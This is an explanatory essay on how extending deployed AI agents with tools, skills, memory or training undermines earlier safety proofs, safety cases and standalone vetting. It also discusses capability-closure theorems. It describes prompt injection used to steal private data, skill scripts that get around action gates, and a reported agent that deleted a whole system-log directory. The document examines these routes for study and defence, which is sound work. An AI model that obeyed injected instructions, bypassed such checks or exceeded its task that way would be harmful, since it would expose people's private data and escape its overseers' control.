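# Adding new abilities to artificial agents after deployment, and what it does to safety assurance

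## What does it mean to give a working agent a new ability?

An artificial agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Most current agents consist of a language model plus software that lets the model act, for example by searching a database, editing a file or sending a message. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes them as systems that pursue goals over many steps, alternating between reasoning and calls to outside programs. Other agents are robots. Before an agent goes into service, its developers or buyers usually check how it behaves. Afterwards, an administrator may connect it to a mailbox, a user may download instructions for a new kind of task, or the agent may store notes from its own work and use them later. An extension is any addition made after the original checks that changes what the agent can do. The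 safety question is how far the results of those checks still hold for the extended agent.

In an invented example, a medical clinic had an assistant that could read patient records, draft letters and book appointments. Drafts stayed in the clinic's system until a member of staff signed and posted them, and bookings went into the clinic's own calendar. Before switching the assistant on, the clinic checked it against one rule, that no identifiable record reaches an outsider. A record is identifiable if a reader could work out whose it is, and an outsider is anyone except the patient and the clinic's staff. The assistant passed, and some months later the clinic gave it access to e-mail.

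Giving the clinic's assistant e-mail adds a capability, meaning something the agent can do or bring about, whether or not it would choose to. An agent's disposition is what it tends to do with its capabilities. Whether the assistant would ever send a patient's file to a stranger is a question about its disposition, and the clinic had little reason to ask it before the assistant could send anything.

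### Assurance, verification and testing

Assurance is all the evidence and argument that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Verification and testing both contribute evidence, but they support claims of different strength.

Verifying a system means showing, by proof or exhaustive checking, that the system or a model of it satisfies a stated property. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes the most successful technique, model checking. An engineer writes a mathematical model $M$ that defines all the system's possible executions, and a program checks whether every execution satisfies a logical property $\varphi$. If they all do, the engineer can write $M \models \varphi$. The result covers cases nobody thought of, but only within $M$, and it applies to the real system only as far as $M$ resembles it.

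Testing runs the system itself on chosen cases. It needs no model of the system, but it does not show what happens in other cases. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that formal verification of systems that learned their behavior from data "may currently be beyond our capabilities", which leaves testing. Language models learn their behavior this way. The clinic could therefore verify some of the software around the language model, for instance that no function on the assistant's list writes to an outside address, but it would have to test the rest.

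A third activity, validation, concerns the requirement: did the clinic pick the right rule in the first place?

### Turning moral behaviour into something checkable

Nobody can run a model checker on "do no harm", because the phrase does not pick out any event that a program could look for. Engineers replace it with narrower statements such as "never delete a user's file". That one names an action and an object, and a log of the agent's actions can settle whether it happened. It is a safety property, a requirement that some stated bad thing never happens. The clinic's rule has the same form:

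$$\Box\,\neg\,\big(\text{reaches}(r,x)\wedge \text{identifiable}(r)\wedge \text{outsider}(x)\big)$$

The box means "at every point in every execution", $r$ stands for any record and $x$ for any person.

Translating a broad moral rule into a list of specific properties loses some of the rule's meaning. For example, an agent that overwrites every file with blanks satisfies the property "never deletes files", even though it destroys their contents. Somebody therefore has to judge whether the list is long enough.

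Even a careful list of values can go wrong once a machine reasons from it, as Dennis and Fisher found with a simulated smart home. The house could switch on the lights and try to evacuate the occupants, and it followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology. Under that principle, an action with good and bad consequences is permissible only if the good outweighs the bad, nobody intends the bad, and no bad consequence is the means to a good one. The designers gave the occupants' safety a value of +10 and burning electric light a value of −1. They then simulated a fire at night, when people could see to leave only with the lights on. Burning electric light had become the means to safety, so the principle forbade the evacuation and the house did not attempt it. Each entry in the model looked reasonable, and the people affected might well have approved it. The designers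 wanted a much simpler property than the theory, that in a fire the house always chooses to evacuate, by day or by night, whatever else is true.

An uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing illustrates the method. The designers ranked four harms from most to least serious, starting with injury to people, followed by injury to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. They listed four possible landing sites: an empty field, an empty public road, a field under power lines and a field with people in it. The model checker went through the possible combinations of available sites and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft would land on the road only when no empty field was available. This is a precise result about moral conduct, but it covers only these four landing sites.

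Both machines evaluate right and wrong as they run, unlike many machines that have a moral job to do. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor called the simpler kind implicit ethical agents, whose designers have built the ethics in, usually as a safeguard. For example, a cash machine checks the balance and caps the day's withdrawals, and a warning device alerts the pilot when the ground is close. Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information about many kinds of situation and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. (Moor's other two kinds are things whose actions merely have ethical consequences, such as a digital watch that makes its owner punctual, and full ethical agents, such as adult humans, who have consciousness and free will.) Moor thought it too modest to aim only for implicit agents. Dennis and Fisher add a practical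 reason for wanting explicit ones: designers cannot settle in advance what the right action will be in changing surroundings.

The language model in the clinic's assistant can discuss medical confidentiality at length, and training may have made it careful. But much of the protection for patient records was implicit, because the assistant had no way to send them out of the building. Once the assistant can send e-mail, the clinic must either build a new safeguard or rely on the model's judgement about who should receive what information.

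### The ways of extending an agent

| Extension | Who usually makes the change | Does the model change? | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool or connector: a function the agent can call | A developer or administrator | No | Sending e-mail |
| Skill: a package of instructions, often with scripts | A user, who often copies a stranger's work; sometimes the agent | No | A guide to writing referral letters |
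| Memory | The agent, as it works | No | A note that one doctor likes copies to go to a colleague |
| Further training | The model's developer, or a firm adapting the model | Yes | Training on the clinic's past letters |
| Workflow: the fixed order of steps and approvals | A developer | No | Letters go out after an automatic check, without a signature |
| Robot action | The robot's engineers, or a learning process they set up | The planning model need not; a learned movement brings a new or retrained controller | A delivery robot learns to open the drug cabinet |

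Only further training necessarily changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Agents are often extended in other ways because the routines they need depend on tools and office conventions that change faster than anyone can retrain a model, according to Badhe and colleagues. These other methods can still make an agent more capable. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that on *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents with and without skills, human-curated skills raised the share of tasks passed by an average of 16.2 percentage points. A smaller model with such skills could outperform a larger one without them. So the model's abilities when tested alone are a poor guide to what the agent can do.

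A program's behavior can also change when its code does not. Moor imagined a program that compares dates by the last two digits of the year. It behaves well until 2000 and badly afterwards.

The kinds of extension also differ in how much anyone can check before use. Badhe and colleagues count a tool as verifiable because it has a schema, a formal description of the inputs it accepts. They also count a workflow with a fixed graph of steps as verifiable, but rate skills as only partly verifiable and memory as not verifiable at all. Verification of tools has limits, because a schema can guarantee that every call to an e-mail function has a well-formed address and a message body, but not whose address the model will put there.

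Jiang and colleagues distinguish memory, which stores what happened, from skills, which encode how to act. In practice, an agent can turn one into the other. In 2025 Anthropic, which introduced the skill format, hoped that agents would eventually write their own skills. Its coding agent, Claude Code, now does so in at least one routine case. When a user asks it to verify a change and it has no instructions for launching the program, it works out the steps and saves them as a skill, which it follows in later sessions and other agents follow too.

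### What happens when someone installs a skill

A skill is a folder. It contains a main instruction file, headed by a name and a short description, and sometimes scripts and reference documents. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing one to putting together an onboarding guide for a new employee. The worked example in Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the company's current documentation, is a skill for handling PDF files:

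1. A user copies the folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. In Claude Code, a folder in the user's home directory serves all of that person's projects on the machine, and a folder in a shared code repository reaches everybody who works there.
2. When a session starts, the software puts the skill's name and description into the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before any request. This takes about 100 tokens (word fragments), so a user can install a great many skills at little cost.
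3. The user asks for a summary of a PDF. The request matches the description, and the agent reads the main instruction file into its context, the text the model is working from.
4. The instructions mention a second file, about filling in forms. The task involves no form, so the agent leaves that file unread.
5. Where the instructions call for a script, the agent runs it through the command line and receives only the output. The script's code never enters the context.

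The last step saves tokens. It also means that the model may act on the result of a program it has not read.

The skill does not acquire its own account or rights at any step. Its instructions become text in a session that is already running, and the agent runs its scripts with the agent's own permissions. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Maliciousness* that installation grants a skill authority, meaning the standing to direct the agent, but no privilege that the session did not already hold. If the clinic's assistant can open every patient's record, then a skill for laying out referral letters can direct it to open them all. Of the 6,309 marketplace listings that Pandey and colleagues examined, half carried evidence that they could run shell commands, which are general-purpose instructions for controlling a computer.

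*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts skills, which run locally with the user's own privileges, with two other kinds of extension. In an ordinary function call, the code runs on a server and can do only what the host application exposes. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting agents to tools that run on separately administered servers.

Those privileges vary by host. Through Anthropic's API, a skill runs in a sealed container without network access. In Claude Code, it has the same network access as any other program on the computer. The same skill can therefore give an agent different abilities on different hosts.

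According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the author of a Claude Code skill can list "allowed tools" in its header, which the agent may then use without asking the user during the turn that invokes the skill. The list doesn't restrict the agent to those tools, and every other tool stays callable under the usual settings. Anthropic advises users to treat a skill like software they are about to install and to read all of it first. Harm from skills published by strangers is well documented.

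That reading has become a large job. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 15,082 skills from one public marketplace, skillsmp.com, in December 2025, about two months after the format appeared. A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 73,193 from the same site using the same method, an alphabetical run through its search function. By March 2026, *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) had collected 238,180 distinct skills from three other marketplaces and the code-hosting site GitHub. Because the sources differ, this figure can't be compared with the earlier two to measure growth. A later snapshot in *SkillsBench* reached 2,014,000, but it removed duplicates only within each source, so a skill listed by several sources was counted once for each. None of these figures measures installations.

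Agent skills are mostly prose. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined 84,200 skills on GitHub and found scripts in only 14.6% of them, so tools that analyse program code have little to check. Skills also change often. Across 750,898 changes to those skills, 83.1% of successive changes came within a week of each other, though the sample favours active skills because it excluded any with three changes or fewer. Updates can arrive without a new decision by the user. When someone signs in to Claude Code with an Anthropic account, the software checks that account for changed skills about every ten minutes during active work and loads the new versions mid-session.

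## Which earlier guarantees stop holding when an ability is added?

Verification establishes that a property $\varphi$ holds in every execution, provided that the agent can take only the actions in a set $A$ and the world responds to those actions as the model assumes. Suppose the clinic had verified the software around its assistant. The set $A$ would contain the three original functions (reading, drafting and booking), the model would assume that no draft leaves the building unsigned, and $\varphi$ would be the clinic's rule about identifiable records. Adding e-mail makes the first condition false, because the assistant can now take an action outside $A$. The result is still correct for the original system, but it no longer applies to the one the clinic is running.

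### Adding and removing sequences of actions

Logicians call one execution of a system, written out as a sequence of states, a trace. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces. In the definition that *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) uses, a system whose possible traces form the set $T$ satisfies the property $P$ exactly when

$$T \subseteq P$$

Suppose a change to the system gives it a new set of traces $T'$. If the change only removed traces, then $T' \subseteq T \subseteq P$, and the old proof still covers everything the system can do. If the change added traces, those lie outside $T$, so the old proof doesn't cover them. They may all be acceptable, but nobody has shown that, and the system violates the property if even one is not.

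*Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) explains that a violation of a safety property appears in a finite opening stretch of the trace, called a "bad prefix", and that nothing later can undo it. Once a stranger has a patient's file, for example, recalling the message does not help. Because violations can't be undone, the beginning of a safe sequence is also safe, so safety properties still hold when blocking an action cuts a sequence short. Requirements that something good eventually happens can fail in that case. If the clinic disabled the booking function, its records would be as safe as before, but no patient would get an appointment.

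*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan for a language-model agent as a finite sequence of actions drawn from the agent's tool set, so adding a tool enlarges the set of possible plans. Ignoring what each call contains, the clinic's three functions allow 243 five-step sequences, and adding e-mail as a fourth raises the number to 1,024. All 781 new sequences include at least one e-mail.

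Before the change, the clinic's assistant would read a record, draft a letter and wait for a signature. Now it can also read a record and send it to address $x$. The old proof was easy because no function wrote to an outside address. A new proof would also have to establish whose address $x$ is and whether the record is identifiable.

This reasoning applies to requirements that can be judged one trace at a time. Many secrecy policies instead require comparing traces, for example to determine what an observer would see if the secret were different, as Finkbeiner and Zimmermann (2016) explain in *The First-Order Logic of Hyperproperties*. Even removing traces can violate some of these policies. Suppose callers ask the clinic's assistant whether a neighbor is a patient. The assistant always declines to answer about patients, and about other people it sometimes declines and sometimes says no,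 so a refusal doesn't reveal whether the neighbor is a patient. If an update makes the assistant always say no about people who are not patients, it only removes traces, but every refusal then reveals that the person is a patient.

### A proof about a robot and a hole

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, proved a theorem that refers explicitly to the action set. The theorem is about a consequence engine, a component that simulates each action available to a robot, predicts the effects on the robot and people nearby, and passes on only the least harmful actions. Winfield's group had earlier tested the idea on small robots moving around a hole, with other robots playing humans who walked towards it. The group proposed scoring a safe outcome 0, a collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10, so that the robot would bump into a person to prevent a fall.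 The robot succeeded every time when one human was in danger, but with two it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt the scenario as a program on a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. The model checker confirmed that the robot always reached its destination. It could not confirm that the humans never fell, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and a human, leaving the robot no straight path. The researchers could prove the narrower property that a human did not fall if the robot believed that the human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them.

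Then they checked the engine by itself, without the grid. A test environment offered it four abstract actions, $a_1$ to $a_4$, and attached to each some combination of four predicted outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision, the robot in a collision. That makes 16 possible predictions for each action and 65,536 for the four together. The checker went through them all and established, in simplified notation:

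$$\Box\big(\text{sel}(a_1)\wedge \text{fall}(a_1)\rightarrow \text{fall}(a_2)\wedge \text{fall}(a_3)\wedge \text{fall}(a_4)\big)$$

Here $\text{sel}(a)$ means that the engine selects action $a$, and $\text{fall}(a)$ means that it predicts the human will fall if the robot does $a$. The engine selects an action that it predicts will lead to a fall only when it predicts a fall for every other action too.

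Suppose the robot's owner fits a loudspeaker so that the robot can shout a warning. The list gains a fifth action, and the right-hand side needs another term, $\text{fall}(a_5)$, which the checker never examined. The old formula may well remain true of the four old actions, but it no longer implies that no better action was available. An engineer could probably close this gap with little work, since the selection rule picks the action with the lowest total harm from a list of any length, but this would still require a new argument or a new run of the checker.

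### New abilities can create new duties

The loudspeaker also changes what people can reasonably expect of the robot. When the robot could only move, it could not help a human on the far side of the hole. Once it can shout, staying silent as that human walks into the hole is a failure to warn.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give a definition that captures this change. They compare what the agent did, $a$, with each alternative $a'$ that it could have chosen. The first ingredient is how much less likely the alternative would have made the bad outcome $o$:

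$$\delta_{a,a'}=\max\big(0,\;\Pr(o \text{ if } a)-\Pr(o \text{ if } a')\big)$$

They reduce this difference when the alternative would have cost the agent more, and take the largest result over all alternatives:

$$\text{blame}(a)=\max_{a'\in A}\;\delta_{a,a'}\cdot\frac{N-\max(c(a')-c(a),\,0)}{N}$$

The function $c$ gives the cost of an action, and a larger $N$ makes cost matter less. If the human will certainly fall whichever way the robot moves, every difference is zero and so is the blame. If a shout would cut the chance of a fall to 0.3 and has zero cost, the blame for staying silent is 0.7. With probabilities and costs held fixed, adding actions cannot lower the maximum. A new ability can therefore make the robot blameworthy for an omission that was previously blameless.

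The definition also limits how much blame a new ability adds. An alternative counts only if it would have improved the outcome in question, and one that requires a great sacrifice counts for little. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man could have saved another only by giving up his own life, and people do not usually blame him for declining.

Suppose a laboratory result arrives at the clinic on a Friday evening and shows that a patient needs treatment that night. The old assistant could only draft a letter for Monday's signature, but the new one can e-mail the doctor on call. The confidentiality rule does not require it to do so, because an assistant that never sends anything also satisfies the rule. Somebody has to add a duty to report, such as "never leave an urgent result unreported for more than an hour". The clinic could instead decide that telephoning urgent results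 is the laboratory's job and forbid the assistant to send them. That may be sensible, but the clinic did not have to decide this before the assistant had e-mail.

In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz describes a care robot that must consult a remote supervisor before giving any medicine. Its patient is in severe pain and asks for a painkiller that the robot knows to be harmless in this case, but the connection to the supervisor is down. The robot must either break its instructions or let the patient suffer. It faces this dilemma only because it can hand over medicine. Forbidding more actions would not resolve the dilemma, because a robot barred from doing anything harmful can end up doing nothing, which is also harmful here.

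### Wrong predictions and missing rules

A safety guarantee can stop holding because the agent has new actions that the original analysis didn't include. This failure is the easiest to notice, because anyone can compare two lists of functions. The guarantee can also fail when the list is up to date. The model of an action's effects may be wrong, the safety requirement may never have covered the harm, or the safety argument may have relied on the agent being unable to do something it can now do.

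Suppose the clinic adds the e-mail function to its model and proves that the assistant writes only to a patient's own address. The model assumes that such a message reaches only the patient. If one patient's address forwards everything to an inbox that the whole family reads, the record still reaches outsiders, even though the proof is correct. An extension can also change the effect of an old action. If the clinic's calendar starts sending invitations by e-mail, "book an appointment" discloses the reason for the visit to everyone on the invitation, even though the booking function itself hasn't changed.

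*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) treats adding an ability as a change in the agent's transition model, the function that gives the next state of the world from the current state and the chosen action. A tool brings in uncertainty from outside the agent's reasoning. In the survey's example, a user asked an agent to free up disk space by cleaning logs, and the agent deleted the whole directory of system logs, which destabilized the machine. The survey attributes this to poor planning and an ambiguous goal. A model of the agent that recorded the action only as "removes old logs" would not have predicted the damage.

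The consequence engine depends on its predictions in the same way. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield acknowledge that it can perform no better than its simulator, which looks only one action ahead. The robot may therefore take a harmless action that puts it in a position where every further action does harm.

A new task can create two separate problems, wrong predictions and missing rules. In *What if*, Rolf and Crook imagine an owner sending a household robot to fetch money from a cash machine. The robot may predict badly how pedestrians move or how the machine responds. It may also have no concept of possession, because at home it could pick up any object its owner wanted. If the machine doesn't dispense the cash, the robot might steal the money. Better predictions would not prevent this, because the robot could predict the theft exactly and still have no rule against it.

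The clinic's rule has gaps of this kind. It covers only disclosure, but an assistant with e-mail could also forward a mistaken diagnosis to a patient or write to a pharmacy in the doctor's name. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of run-time guardrails, uses three example policies for an assistant that can send e-mail and move money. The first, which is close to the clinic's rule, forbids e-mailing personal data to anyone not on an approved list. The second caps daily transfers to each recipient. The third, which would serve no purpose for an assistant that could not send anything, forbids sending anything more once the user revokes the assistant's access.

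Even the disclosure rule becomes harder to apply. *What Can Be Enforced?* certifies behavior only against fixed predicates, such as a test for whether a text contains personal data, and does not claim "universal semantic safety". Such a test may class a letter as anonymous because it omits the patient's name, even though it mentions a rare disease and a small village that together could identify the patient. That mistake did no harm while drafts stayed inside the clinic, but it can disclose the patient's identity now that drafts can leave.

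Numerical values have the same weakness as written rules. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) describes a smart home that assigns poor visibility a value of −10 in the evening and 0 at night, when people are asleep. Either number would be wrong at the other time. The paper defines an ethical reasoner as a function of the situation, the encoded values and the available actions. Adding an ability changes the available actions and often the situations, but the encoded values stay the same unless someone revises them.

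### Arguments from inability

Much of the clinic's original protection came from its assistant being unable to send anything. An inability argument is a case that a system is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question. *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) builds on Moor's implicit ethical agents and counts an agent as meeting an expectation implicitly when it has no way to break it. To show that such an agent complies, its makers must establish "negative facts" about it, meaning things it cannot or does not do.

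Their formal definition classifies a machine relative to a particular set of options. A machine is implicitly ethical for that set only if everything it treats as permitted really is permitted, and any other action would be a defect because the manufacturer has promised that it will not occur. If an assistant gains the option of sending a record to a stranger, it stops being implicitly ethical unless the manufacturer can extend its promise to cover that option. The new option does not make the assistant explicitly ethical either, because that would require it to distinguish between its options by their ethical qualities.

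Adding an ability can also change who is responsible for an accident. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues compare the implicit case to a toaster that electrocutes its user, where the machine is defective and ordinary product liability applies. When safety depends on the agent's own decisions, a bad result no longer proves a defect, and they consider existing liability law inadequate. A record leaked through the old assistant would have pointed to a malfunction, but if the new assistant e-mails one to the wrong person, the software may have worked as designed and made a bad decision.

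Developers of advanced AI make inability arguments in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual steps. A red team, a group that looks for ways to cause harm, identifies strategies that users or the system might pursue. It then designs safer proxy tasks that the system would have to master first, such as opening an account on an online job marketplace. The developer shows that the system fails these tasks even after being trained for them. The argument also needs an explicit premise that systems will remain incapable "even as they learn or are modified during the deployment window", and adding an ability is one such modification.

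Clymer and colleagues illustrate the difference between inability and control with the theft of a diamond. An infant could not steal it anywhere, while an adult in jail is prevented only as long as the jail holds. By this standard the clinic had a control argument, because the language model could always have written a message to a stranger and only lacked a way to send it. A strict inability argument is about what the system could do without restrictions, so giving the system e-mail should not defeat it.

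Even a strict safety argument has to allow for better scaffolding (the software that surrounds a model and helps it act) than the testers used. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team will probably not find the best scaffolding for a task. They therefore ask developers to show a margin of safety, for example that the system also fails easier versions of the task. Extensions reduce this margin by making agents more capable. Agents passed more *SkillsBench* tasks with human-curated skills than without, so a developer who measures the margin without skills may overestimate it.

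*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected early safety cases to rely on inability arguments, which would stop holding as systems crossed dangerous capability thresholds. That prediction concerned more powerful systems, but adding a tool or skill can also push an existing model past a threshold. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that this literature treats a safety case mainly as a justification written after development and neglects its use in managing hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism is only partly fair to Clymer and colleagues, who want auditors to keep investigating whether a case still holds and to revoke certification if it doesn't. They also want a fresh assessment whenever a developer extends the deployment window, but a developer can add a new ability during that window without extending it.

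### Can checks before deployment ever be enough?

Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, argues that checks before deployment are useful but not enough for agents that evolve. Such a check determines whether a set of rules guarantees the desired behavior whatever happens later in an open environment. An agent that learns may acquire new rules, or form goals that its designers did not foresee. For some properties, she argues, a full check may then be difficult or impossible, even if engineers repeat it every time the agent learns something. Model checking takes a great deal of computation, and often requires translating the agent into the checker's language partly by hand. Testing is not enough either, because nobody can list every critical scenario.

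Her argument is strongest for agents that write their own memories and skills, since they may change many times a day. It is weaker for the clinic's e-mail, which was a single change on a known date. The administrator could have delayed that change until somebody had checked it.

Costantini proposes that the agent check itself as it runs. The designer writes constraints that name a series of past events, a property that should then hold over some interval, and a countermeasure if the property fails. Costantini recommends combining these with checks made before the agent runs, and admits that both methods examine only the behaviors a designer has singled out. Run-time checking can therefore catch an unforeseen action that violates a constraint, but it can't catch harms that the designer never described.

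For language-model agents, checks made before a plan runs and checks made during the run both have limits. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found that static methods, which check a plan before it runs, assume a finite workflow fixed in advance, while language models make up their plans as they go. Run-time monitors can handle such plans, but a monitor that examines one action cannot assess later actions the model has not yet generated. No study in the review offered a method that both covered whole plans and scaled to open-ended ones.

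One reply to Costantini is that a proof can cover an ethical governor instead of the agent's abilities. The governor is a separate component that examines proposed actions and blocks those that break set constraints, so it can stay the same while the agent changes. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes a variant built into an uncrewed aircraft. The variant picks the least unethical plan available. When the brakes fail on the runway, the aircraft requests new routes from an outside planner, each labeled with the ethical concerns it might violate. Turning left risks the aircraft and some runway lights, turning right risks the aircraft and a member of staff, and going straight on risks a collision with a crewed aircraft. The agent turns left. The selection rule works here even though none of the three routes was in the agent's own plan library.

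Dennis and Fisher later described checking a governor by itself, with two or three candidate tasks and every possible ranking of them under Asimov's laws of robotics. The result holds whatever the tasks are. The four abstract actions in the consequence-engine proof could also stand for any actions, so an engineer could replace one with a new action and the proof would still hold.

The proof applies to the real agent only if the labels are right. The aircraft prototype used hard-coded stand-ins for the planners, customized to each scenario, so the researchers supplied the labels themselves. The right label also depends on context. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. The researchers could list every phase of a flight, but the clinic cannot list every circumstance in which its assistant might send an e-mail. If a message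 that discloses a record is labeled harmless, the governor will let it through, which the proof does not rule out.

*Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) describes a gate that allows an action only when verifiers have certified three or four conditions for that kind of action. An action based on something the model made up can wrongly go ahead only if the list omits a relevant condition, the action bypasses the gate, or a verifier certifies something false. The paper bounds only the probability of a false certificate, which is at most the sum of the verifiers' error rates, or 4% for four conditions at 1% each. It gives conditions for five actions (clicking, typing, opening an address, sending and extracting) and leaves open whether the method carries over to new kinds of action, such as database administration. Adding an ability can easily cause the other two failures. A new tool has no list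 of conditions until someone writes one, and a skill's script that sends mail through the command line bypasses a gate that checks only the e-mail function.

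## How can abilities that are safe alone be unsafe together?

Suppose the clinic's administrator had checked each ability separately. An assistant that can open every patient's record but cannot send anything keeps the confidentiality rule. So does an assistant that can e-mail anyone but cannot open a record, because it has nothing confidential to send. But an assistant with both abilities can send a patient's file to a stranger. Standalone vetting, which checks one extension without the others it will run beside, would have approved the e-mail function.

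### Computing what an agent can reach

The closure of a set of abilities is everything an agent can reach by combining them. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) defines it using rules of the form $S\to T$, which mean that an agent with every ability in the set $S$ also has every ability in $T$. For a starting set $A$, the closure $\text{cl}(A)$ is the smallest set that contains $A$ and that no rule can enlarge. To find it, a program applies every rule whose conditions are met, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears.

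The clinic needs one rule:

$$\{\text{read},\ \text{e-mail}\}\to\{\text{disclose}\}$$

Here "disclose" means being able to show a stranger an identifiable record. The closures before and after the change are:

$$\text{cl}(\{\text{read, draft, book}\})=\{\text{read, draft, book}\}$$

$$\text{cl}(\{\text{read, draft, book, e-mail}\})=\{\text{read, draft, book, e-mail, disclose}\}$$

The closure of e-mail alone is just e-mail.

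Rules can also form chains. In Spera's example, a travel assistant can initially understand a request and look up the customer's profile. Understanding the request lets it search for flights and hotels, and those searches together with the profile let it compare prices. Over five rounds, eight rules add ten abilities to the original two. The last ability added is selling a flight, a hotel and insurance as a discounted package.

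Computing the closure is fast, with a running time proportional to the total size of the rules. The program counts the unmet conditions for each rule, lowers the count when the agent gains one of them, and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. Writing the rules is much harder, because a harmful combination that nobody thought of will not show up in the closure.

Adding an ability can never shrink a closure, so in this model no extension makes an agent safer, although real extensions sometimes do. For example, if the clinic installed a filter that reliably blocked mail to outsiders, the rule above would no longer be true, and an engineer would have to delete that rule.

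### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

Let $F$ be the set of forbidden abilities, and call a set $A$ safe if its closure contains none of them, that is, if $\text{cl}(A)\cap F=\varnothing$. Spera's theorem, from March 2026, is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The proof is an example with three abilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $f$, of which only $f$ is forbidden, and one rule:

$$\{u_1,u_2\}\to\{f\}$$

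The sets $\{u_1\}$ and $\{u_2\}$ are each safe, because the rule requires both abilities and so never applies to either set alone. Their union meets both conditions, so its closure is $\{u_1,u_2,f\}$, which contains the forbidden ability $f$. The example of the clinic's assistant has the same structure.

No smaller example exists. Each of the two safe sets must contain an ability that the other lacks, since otherwise their union would be one of the two sets. Neither of those abilities can be the forbidden one, so any example needs at least three abilities.

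The example also needs a rule with two joint conditions. Suppose that every rule had only one. Then anything the agent could reach from $A\cup B$ would lie at the end of a chain of single steps from one starting ability. That ability belongs to $A$ or to $B$, so one of the two sets could have reached the same thing without the other:

$$\text{cl}(A\cup B)=\text{cl}(A)\cup\text{cl}(B)$$

If combining extensions gave an agent only the abilities that each provides alone, extensions that provide no forbidden ability separately would provide none together, and vetting each one alone would be enough. Standalone vetting fails when a harm requires several ingredients and different extensions supply them.

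The clinic could keep its rule by checking each extension separately and rejecting any that can send anything out of the building. No combination of the accepted extensions could then disclose a record, so Spera goes too far in concluding that any architecture relying only on checks of single components is "structurally incomplete". But the clinic could then never add e-mail, even to an assistant with no access to records.

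### The same idea in security

Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied privilege escalation through combined capabilities for decades, and describes the contribution as a precise form of the phenomenon for AI agents. In *Capability Safety as Datalog*, Spera (2026) restates the theorem in a simple logical language for querying databases, where the example is a single rule, "$p_1$ and $p_2$ imply $q$". Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, cite a 1988 result by McCullough about noninterference, a secrecy property under which secret activity has no effect on what outsiders observe. McCullough showed that connecting two systems with this property can produce a system without it. Researchers later looked for leaks between Android apps, and by 2017 one project had analysed about 13 million pairs of apps.

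People who build agents use a version with three conditions. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Language models tend to follow instructions wherever they find them, so an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or a message, which is called prompt injection. If the agent also has private data and a way to send it, the attacker can steal the data. The clinic's assistant already had private data, and access to a mailbox supplies the other two conditions, since anybody can write to the assistant and it can write back.

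Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same observation into a limit. An unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. Meta warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. The clinic's assistant could disclose a record without any attacker, by sending it to the wrong address, so the two-condition rule is the right one for accidents.

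When harm requires three abilities together, testing them singly or in pairs will not reveal it. Every pair is safe, so a checker that tested only pairs would approve the unsafe set of three.

### Errors in the paper

Spera is affiliated with a company, Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent protects the March paper's methods, according to a note on its first page. Spera therefore has a commercial interest in the framework, but this hardly matters for the theorem, which a reader can check in a minute. Three other claims in the paper are wrong, although the theorem does not depend on them.

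Spera claims that gains in closure are submodular, meaning that an ability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. The paper's example refutes this. Adding $u_2$ to an empty set gains one element, but adding it to $\{u_1\}$ gains two, because $u_1$ and $u_2$ together satisfy a rule that produces a third element.

The mistake matters in practice because Spera uses the claim to guarantee that a greedy search, which always picks the ability with the largest immediate gain, achieves at least 63% of the best possible result. Suppose that $u_1$ and $u_2$ unlock a hundred further abilities, but only together, while $v_1$ and $v_2$ unlock one each. A greedy search limited to two picks would choose $v_1$ and $v_2$ and end with 4 abilities, whereas choosing $u_1$ and $u_2$ would give 102. An auditor who ranks extensions by what each adds alone would also overlook $u_1$ and $u_2$.

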